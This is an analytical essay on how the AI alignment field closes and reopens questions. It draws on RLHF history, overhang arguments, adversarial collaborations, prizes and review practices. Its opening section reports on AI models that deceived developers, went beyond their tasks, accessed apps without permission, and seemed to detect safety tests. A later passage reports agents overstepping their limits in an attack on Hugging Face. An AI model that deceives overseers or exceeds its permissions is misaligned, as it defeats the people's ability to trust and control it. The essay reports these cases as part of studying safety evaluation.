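OpenAI supplied some evidence in September 2026. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

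Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, summarises her reasons: it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", and the next version was apparently more capable but behaved worse.

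This episode supports the case for learning by repeated attempts, since OpenAI noticed the problem before release and plans to build later versions on the same base model. But it counts against the belief that current methods are enough, because they had just produced a model that the company would not sell.

The decision also rested on tests of doubtful reliability. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had judged fit for release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A LessWrong commentary on the model's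 safety report, *GPT-6 Astra*, had already objected that companies can't rely on tests of everyday use to support broad claims about alignment.

OpenAI, at least, isn't treating the question as closed. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the company's new safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to its computing needs. The July attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI a strong reason to accept the extra computing.

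Optimistic researchers are more likely to close the question by leaving the field than by announcing a consensus. If people who think current methods are enough leave, and funders come to agree with them, fewer people will study the long-horizon training that worries Hubinger most. If the optimists were wrong, the field would then be as badly placed to find out as Zollman's doctors were. Greenblatt adds that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. If so, a forecast like Dalrymple's could become too optimistic if it led enough people to relax.

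## What has early closure cost alignment, and what has it saved?

Nobody has added up the harm that alignment's early assumptions did to the field. A precise figure is impossible, because it would depend on what researchers would have done instead. Some of the possible harms have better evidence than others. Researchers may have spent years on work that depended on a doubtful premise, left other approaches untried, or discouraged critics and recruits who could have corrected them. They may also have made strategic decisions that are hard to reverse, such as helping to start an AI company.

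### Work that depended on a doubtful premise

The clearest example of early closure harming alignment research is the coherence argument. For years no one challenged its premise about theorems, and this narrowed the search for an AI that accepts shutdown. The harm was probably small, since few people worked on that problem and Thornley's later proposal started from their failure to solve it.

A commenter on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay about the field's recent history, gives a newer example. Redwood Research worked on AI control, research into stopping an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for reasons that depended on its own position and the strategic situation. Many junior researchers took up the same work without understanding those reasons, and the commenter thinks they largely wasted their time. Their funders and training programmes expected them to start building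 things by the third day. This is one person's impression, and nobody has counted the projects.

As an invented example, suppose a field has 600 researchers, about as many as did technical AI safety work in 2025, and 30 per cent of them rely on the same premise for three years. If the premise is false and half of their work is wasted as a result, the field loses 270 researcher-years.

1. The premise supports the work of 180 researchers.
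2. In three years they do 540 researcher-years of work.
3. If the premise is false, they waste 270 of those.
4. If a review has a 5 per cent chance of overturning the premise, it saves 0.05 × 270 = 13.5 researcher-years on average.

A review that took five people a year would be worth doing even if it had only a 2 per cent chance of overturning the premise.

The review might be worth less in practice than this calculation suggests. If the reviewers take a year to report, only two years of work remain to be saved, and the value falls to 9 researcher-years. Researchers may also ignore the result, or the reviewers may wrongly reject a sound premise. The people best able to do the review may be those whose time is most valuable elsewhere. But a review that confirms the premise is useful too, because it gives people better grounds for relying on that premise.

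The sum also includes only research time. If a premise leads people to build dangerous technology sooner, the wasted research may be the smallest part of the harm.

### Approaches that few people tried

Around the time OpenAI was founded, Paul Christiano urged alignment researchers to prepare for "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have borne out this prediction. But he says Christiano treated alignment work on such systems as an alternative to understanding intelligence, and so overlooked the possibility that companies might build AI without understanding it while alignment researchers developed a deeper theory and used it to make the AI safe.

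Ngo now works on such a theory, in a field called agent foundations. He points out that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, the main centre for this work, and $30 million to OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers didn't yet take the danger seriously, so their taste was a poor guide to which research to fund.

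The figures are good evidence that the approach received a small share of the money, but not that more money would have led to results. One early contributor to agent foundations calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are building now. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, argued in the comments on Ngo's essay that people who judge research by argument alone are likely to fall for intellectual fads. Ngo replied, correctly, that other scientists often take decades to recognise a breakthrough, though they also take decades to give up on some ideas that never work.

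### Critics and recruits

The cost of people never joining a field is the hardest to document, because they leave few traces. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that value judgements strongly influence empirical alignment research and that researchers manage this influence badly. The paper calls for more outside scrutiny, including from the public. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. It criticizes people who treat superintelligence as destiny for putting it ahead of questions such as democratic governance. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither source identifies a mistake that outsiders would have caught.

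While writing his essay, Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT that discussed criticism of the AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he was scared of the community alienating OpenAI, where he later worked, and writes that he is now horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. His was one vote among many, but it shows how an argument can lose readers for reasons unrelated to its quality.

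The community may also have failed to reward people who acted on its stated beliefs. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways of getting better performance from language models, such as having them write out their reasoning. The group considered these ideas dangerous and did not write them up. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. Kulveit explained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Oliver Habryka replied that among the people around him, having worked at an AI company is "a pretty big hit to your reputation". Each may be right about his own part of the community.

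### Alignment research that made AI more capable

The strategic decisions could have done far more harm than any of this. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives the most detailed account in two essays from 2026. Alignment researchers had long distinguished their work from capabilities research, which increases what AI systems can do. As he describes it, they planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He argues that the community instead became one of the main drivers of capabilities progress.

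Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei all worked on RLHF. Several of them saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided. Ngo says the next step mostly never happened.

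But RLHF turned out to be very good for making products. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT drew on the same techniques. At DeepMind, Irving led the work on a similar chatbot, Sparrow, and chief executive Demis Hassabis later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

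Ngo thinks the line between the two kinds of research disappeared through a chain of justifications. Some people studied the hard problem of supervising superhuman AI. Others worked on RLHF because it might help with that problem, and others built larger models because RLHF needed something capable to train. Each justification sounded plausible, so nearly any improvement in AI could count as helping alignment. Ngo doesn't claim anyone endorsed the whole chain. He understands, for instance, that Christiano opposed the push to scale up OpenAI's models.

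The two kinds of research may also be impossible to separate. On LessWrong, *capybaralet's shortform* points out that an AI is useful only if it is able to do a task and willing to do what people ask. Suppose a model could write good software but tends to ramble instead. A little alignment work makes it useful, perhaps suddenly, but not yet safe, and companies may already be selling it before the work needed to make it safe is done. According to a co-author's comment on Ngo's essay, the study *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested closely tracked general capability.

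Alignment researchers clearly helped create modern chatbots, but how much difference RLHF made is less certain. Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, thinks that comparing OpenAI's small model with the larger one exaggerates RLHF's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters. Ngo conceded that the true figure could be much lower.

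It is also unclear whether people should have seen the problem coming. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a pessimist about alignment, had praised one of the early RLHF papers for measuring how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

### The overhang argument

Some people argued for advancing AI capabilities on purpose, to prevent a sudden jump later. If the world has plenty of computer chips before anyone works out how to use them for advanced AI, whoever does so can apply all the spare hardware at once, and AI may improve very abruptly. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. The advocates argued that using it up early, while AI is still weak, would make later progress slower and easier to manage.

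Christiano applied similar reasoning to spending on language models and to RLHF. He wrote that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang. Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more spare hardware.

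The "danger zone" is the period when AI is close to being able to take over and people can learn the most about how to prevent a takeover.

| | AI enters the danger zone | AI leaves it | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers wait, and chips pile up | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 year |
| Developers start early, and chips stay scarce | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Developers start early, and their success attracts money for chips | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

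If chips stay scarce, an early start means the danger zone ends one year sooner but lasts three years longer. That might be a good trade. If early success leads investors to pay for more chips, people lose four years without gaining anything.

Ngo thinks something like the last row happened. By the figures he cites, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also objects that people used the argument too freely. Whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, they assumed that something else would limit progress later. But safety-minded people found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and the supply of researchers, so little was left to limit progress. Many of them now think AI might soon improve itself through better software alone. If they are right, Ngo says, the work they justified by the hardware overhang was bringing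 that closer.

One commenter answered that Ngo had misread the argument. Its supporters always accepted that AI would arrive sooner, and claimed only that it would improve more slowly once it became dangerous. Even an AI that improved its own software would do so more slowly with fewer chips. This is a fair correction, and with it the argument's logic holds. But another reader noted that AI now seems likely to become dangerous just as spending on hardware is rising fastest, which would be about the worst possible timing. Marks, who defended much of the other work, also called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

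### "Someone else will do it"

Believing the race was inevitable made all of this easier to accept. When Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Ngo describes this reasoning as jumping down a slippery slope, where people decide that an outcome is bound to happen, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contribute a great deal to it.

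He adds that the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher. Ngo writes that safety-minded people were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed in 2022. If staff at each company expect the other two to go ahead, each group can be right that refusing would change little. But if all three groups reason this way, they create the race they assumed was inevitable.

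There was some evidence for the belief, however. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Readers also argued that Facebook, Nvidia and other parts of Google would have carried on whatever alignment researchers did. One estimated that the safety community had brought progress forward by two to four years at most. Ngo himself rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. Some kind of race therefore seems to have been likely, but its timing and who would lead it were much less certain, and both may matter a lot.

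### Would things have gone better otherwise?

Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He thinks nobody can reliably work out the consequences, and that this made it easy for people to justify what they already wanted to do. He mainly criticizes the community because it stopped checking such justifications, especially when they came from powerful people.

Several readers thought Ngo had to address the harder question of whether the benefits of people's work outweighed the harm of speeding up AI. Showing that they sped it up doesn't prove them wrong if they believed the benefits were greater. Marks listed some benefits that Ngo had left out. Today's systems could do much more damage, but mostly don't. Many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for work whose results nobody can check automatically,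 including safety research. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but credited most of that to luck.

Another reader argued to Marks that companies would have fixed the obvious faults anyway, because nobody wants to buy a badly behaved product, and that alignment researchers would have done more good by spending the extra years on problems that are harder to see. The reply was that a fault can be obvious enough that a company hires people to work on it, but not so obvious that the world stops and waits for a solution.

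Nobody can rerun the past decade to test the effects of early closure. The evidence about motives is even weaker, because Ngo relies partly on memory and on guesses about what others were thinking. After readers showed that publication of an important paper had been delayed for about six months, he had to withdraw his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold it back. Ngo's account gives good reason to doubt that these strategic questions received enough scrutiny, but it can't show that more scrutiny would have led to a better outcome.

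### Treating alignment as a problem with a finish line

Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the community, thinks its early members made a different strategic mistake by saying too little about the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of decades. Dai argues that people are harder to persuade that a pause is necessary once they have built careers and reputations on finding a solution. He also traces the idea of a race to the founders, who hoped to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Ngo argues in MIRI's defence that it meant to work out the theory first, so its plan did little damage when it failed.

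Critics of Dai's argument answered that governments would never agree to a pause long enough to help. They may be right, but early alignment researchers did little to test this political forecast. If those researchers had argued for a pause in 2010, they might have been ignored, or they might have given politicians a better-prepared option when the public became interested.

Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, object to the phrase "solve the alignment problem" itself. They say that it often carries five assumptions, any of which may be false:

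- An AI is either aligned or not, with nothing in between.
- Alignment is a single real property, and not a loose collection of different things.
- The problem is mainly technical and scientific.
- People can realistically achieve alignment.
- They can define it clearly enough to measure.

Comparing alignment to the Manhattan Project, which had a definite goal, implies that a company can hire enough good scientists, finish the job and release its AI. Friederich and Dung warn that this picture may push society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

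Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that even solving alignment might not prevent serious harm, because harm can arise from interactions among many people and AI systems. The July attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, since hundreds of agents together did something that none had set out to do alone. But many of those agents also overstepped their own limits, so aligning each one better would probably have helped.

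These arguments describe how a phrase might mislead people but don't measure how often it has. The technical view of alignment can also slow a company down. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its scores on alignment tests, which it could not have done if it had thought alignment couldn't be measured.

### What closure saved

Agreeing on the basics also left researchers more time for everything else. If each of the roughly 300 people doing technical safety work in 2022 had spent two weeks a year arguing about whether advanced AI could be dangerous at all, the debate would have taken more than 11 researcher-years every year, nearly as much as the invented review saved once. The two-week figure is made up, but the example shows why a field might sensibly review a premise now and then without debating it all the time.

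Closure also let people start work on risks that most experts dismissed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on Ngo's essay, recalled that the company told researchers to answer questions about human extinction by calling such talk alarmism from science fiction, then steering the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this took months of internal campaigning. If alignment researchers had waited until their colleagues agreed with them, they would have started years later.

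Many AI researchers outside the alignment community eventually came to see alignment as important. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers read a summary of the alignment problem. Of those who answered, 41 per cent called it very important and another 13 per cent called it one of the most important problems in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time. Alignment researchers who had taken their priorities from this wider group would still have had little reason to hurry.

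This early start is the best-supported benefit of closure, although nobody knows how much safer it has made AI. It mostly required the modest beliefs that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that a very capable machine with bad goals would be dangerous. Researchers didn't need to believe that theorems force an AI to maximise expected utility, or that a race was inevitable. But some of them might never have joined without those bolder claims, because the field would have been easier to ignore if it had offered only a serious possibility of danger.

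## What would make it cheaper to reopen a question?

Anyone who wants to reopen a question has to work through the old arguments, find somewhere to publish, and risk looking like someone who hasn't done the reading. Complexity theorists made reopening questions easier by labelling their assumptions. Alignment researchers and their funders have tried other practices, such as structured debates, prizes and reviews of old work. There is fairly good evidence about what it takes to run these practices, but much less about whether they change anyone's mind.

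### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work together to test their competing predictions. Each side has to address the other's evidence, which makes it harder to cite only favourable results, as the β amyloid researchers did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a version of this on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were experts.

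For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
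|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change overstates the debate's effect. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

The two groups understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments, and they agreed on more than the table suggests. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a huge fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics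 assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans arrived.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most informative for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Whether their own peers changed their minds was also informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal new information. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group can keep the same view for a long time.

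An earlier tournament by the same institute had a similar outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

Adversarial collaborations that run experiments may do a little better. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 people who had joined 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About a third reported a change in beliefs, a quarter reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than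 their usual research. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

Young fields have an extra problem, because their theories can be very different. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which such theories all make predictions may concern only a side issue. Alignment researchers who disagree about future superintelligence could easily end up testing something minor about today's chatbots.

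If the medians are typical, the 22 participants in the AI study spent about 1,200 hours in total, or some seven months of one person's full-time work. That is a small amount of work for a clear account of where two camps differ, but people who expect such a study to produce agreement will probably be disappointed.

### Prizes for criticism

When a few donors provide most of a field's money, researchers may hesitate to tell them that they are wrong. A prize gives researchers a reason to do so. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes worth $225,000 in total, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the earlier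 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views.

Most of the winning essays argued that the danger was smaller than Open Philanthropy believed. When a reader asked how much they had changed the organization's views, Schukraft answered that staff opinions varied, but that the entries had not ended up "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges.

The judges may have known the arguments already or found them weak, so this doesn't show that they were closed-minded. But they rewarded some essays for clearly stating a case whose conclusion they rejected, and they didn't say which arguments had persuaded them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that almost nobody would know what to do with the results. One first-prize essay argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal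 of that essay but hadn't thought to enter it in the contest. Another reader worried that a prize meant to encourage dissent would lead people to defer to the winning essays because Open Philanthropy had chosen them.

The entrants also did much of their work without pay. If each entry took a week, together they did more than two and a half years of work, but Open Philanthropy paid for only six entries. A funder could get more from that effort by publishing what its judges estimated before and after reading the essays, with the reasons for any change.

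### Reviewing old work

Outside peer review addresses the insularity of a field whose members mostly check one another's work. The Unjournal, for example, publishes evaluations and numerical ratings of research without waiting for a journal. Reinstein (2025), in *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal*, counts 45 papers fully evaluated in 2024 and 2025, so the model works, but on a small scale. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the alignment researchers Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review forum posts to learn what peer review in their field might look like.

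LessWrong's annual review addresses a different problem. Readers judge a post when it is new and then rarely look at it again. According to LessWrong, members return to posts that are one to two years old. They spend two weeks nominating posts, about a month writing reviews, and two weeks voting on which ones proved most valuable. By then the early enthusiasm has faded and some flaws have had time to appear.

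In the latest round, 363 people voted. RobertM (2026), in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, praised several reviewers but said that not many reviews had influenced his vote. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* complained that very active users had more influence because only they were likely to spend all 500 of their voting points. Since the voters are members of the forum, the review is better suited to catching a passing fashion than an assumption they all share.

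Good reviews take a lot of effort. In a January 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Review AI Alignment posts*, Rohin Shah said that he often gave authors private feedback. He said that making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

### Predictions and polls

Written predictions make it harder for people to misremember what they used to believe, which was part of the trouble in the dispute over Barnett's post. They take little effort to record. Hubinger's list from 2024 later gave him a specific number to lower. But someone has to define the outcome precisely, and everyone may then have to wait years. Most of the questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's study will have answers in 2030, and even then it will be unclear how much we can learn about 2100 from good forecasts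 about 2030.

What people predict also matters. LessWrong has let members bet on which posts will do well in the annual review. These bets reward members for guessing what the community will like, which may have little to do with what is true.

Polls help counter conformity by letting people who privately doubt a claim find out how many others do. CaML, a group that works on AI alignment, runs monthly polls that take less than five minutes. After finding that people had very different impressions of where the community stood, it ran a round that asked forum readers and a panel of 15 alignment researchers the same questions. One question was about the claim that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models playing the role of a misaligned AI.

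Because these polls are quick, their questions can be ambiguous. One reader said his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on how he interpreted the terms, and another changed an answer after realising what the organisers had meant. A yearly poll with a few precise questions, worded the same way each time, would be more useful. It could also ask whether respondents had worked through the argument themselves.

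### Paying for minority approaches

None of these practices will help much if a community has stopped producing evidence about the alternative, as the doctors in Zollman's model did, so somebody has to keep working on it. The models suggest that a spread of approaches is most valuable when a field is small and its questions are hard, but they don't show how much of its resources a field should put into alternatives.

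In a field of 600 researchers, reserving 5 per cent of posts for unpopular ideas would mean 30 people working on something most of their colleagues considered unpromising, and the colleagues would often be right. A funder could limit the loss by deciding in advance how long the support will last and what results would justify renewing it. It would also need to let people outside the majority choose some of the projects, or it might fund only the kinds of dissent it already finds respectable.

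Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, about 21 times what it spent on prizes in 2023. Steady funding probably produces better criticism than a contest, because people can plan studies that take years. However, the institute measures what people believe about AI risk and doesn't develop a rival approach to alignment.

### The case against reopening

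These results are also a reason to leave many questions closed. If capable people can spend weeks on a disagreement and hardly change their minds, they might do more good by continuing their own work.

Shah made this case in the 2023 discussion. He was a critic of the coherence argument, so he was unlikely to be protecting the founders' views. He expected reviewers to repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether a piece of work was worth doing, instead of examining its details. He guessed that he had already spent about six months on such debates, and said the main difficulty was finding a way to make progress.

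Another participant thought the stakes justified an extraordinary effort, such as two opponents working on nothing else for six months. This participant suspected that most researchers gave their opponents' position perhaps a 5 to 25 per cent chance of being right, which is too high to ignore. Someone else answered that people had already put a lot of work into long-standing disagreements, and that this work had changed the minds of many readers, though not of the people arguing. Changing readers' minds matters because newcomers may soon make up half the field.

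*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, an essay by a member of the LessWrong team, says that deep disagreements often take years to work through. Two people may need only 30 hours to explain their views fully, but they rarely set aside more than four at a time. Readers offered other explanations, including bad methods of arguing and the lack of any incentive to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had more than 30 hours and still disagreed, so time can't be the only obstacle.

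Repeated arguments can also make people less open-minded. In *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he is more hostile and less willing to change his mind in discussions he feels he must join than in those he wants to join. He thinks people should test their beliefs, but shouldn't have to do so on someone else's schedule. Instead of repeating an argument, a community can send newcomers a link to an earlier discussion. One of his readers pointed out that if people refuse to provide the link, there may be no discussion to read. Keeping one up-to-date page with the best objections to a claim and the replies to them would take less work than any of the practices above and would help both sides.

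Some people also raise doubts to delay action. Tobacco companies spent decades making the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. AI companies could also gain from doubt about the dangers of their products, while organisations that raise money to prevent an AI catastrophe benefit if the danger looks settled. A field can partly protect itself by keeping precautions in place while it checks a claim, as doctors usually keep using a treatment during a trial. It can also ask critics to say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them, which is hard to answer for anyone who only wants delay.

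Even honest reviews soon stop being worth the time if they are repeated. In the invented field from the previous section, a false premise would waste 270 researcher-years and a review takes five. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the premise is false, and that a review catches a false premise four times out of five and never rejects a sound one.

| | Chance that the premise is false | Chance that the review finds a fault | Average saving in researcher-years |
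|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 5% | 4% | 10.8 |
| Second review, if the first found nothing | About 1% | About 0.8% | About 2.3 |

Only the first review is worth doing, even if the second team would make different mistakes. A second review would become worthwhile if new evidence raised the chance of a fault or much more work came to depend on the premise.

### When a claim deserves another look

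Four questions can help a reader decide whether to reopen a claim:

- Who last checked it? Look for a named person who worked through the argument or the data. Someone who only cited the claim doesn't count.
- What depends on it? A claim that supports many careers, or a decision that is hard to reverse, deserves more checking than one that supports a single paper.
- What has changed since? A new method, a failed prediction or a new kind of AI system can make an old check out of date.
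- Who outside the group accepts it? Agreement is most informative when it comes from specialists who have examined the claim and would lose nothing by rejecting it.

In 2018 the claim that theorems force advanced AI to maximise expected utility would have done badly on three of these. Alignment writers mostly repeated one another's summaries, the search for an AI that accepts shutdown relied on the claim, and economists had long studied incomplete preferences. Little new evidence had appeared, but a claim that nobody has properly checked deserves a first look even without it. The claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals does much better. Much depends on it, but philosophers outside the field have examined it closely and have mostly objected to the stronger claims that people build on it.
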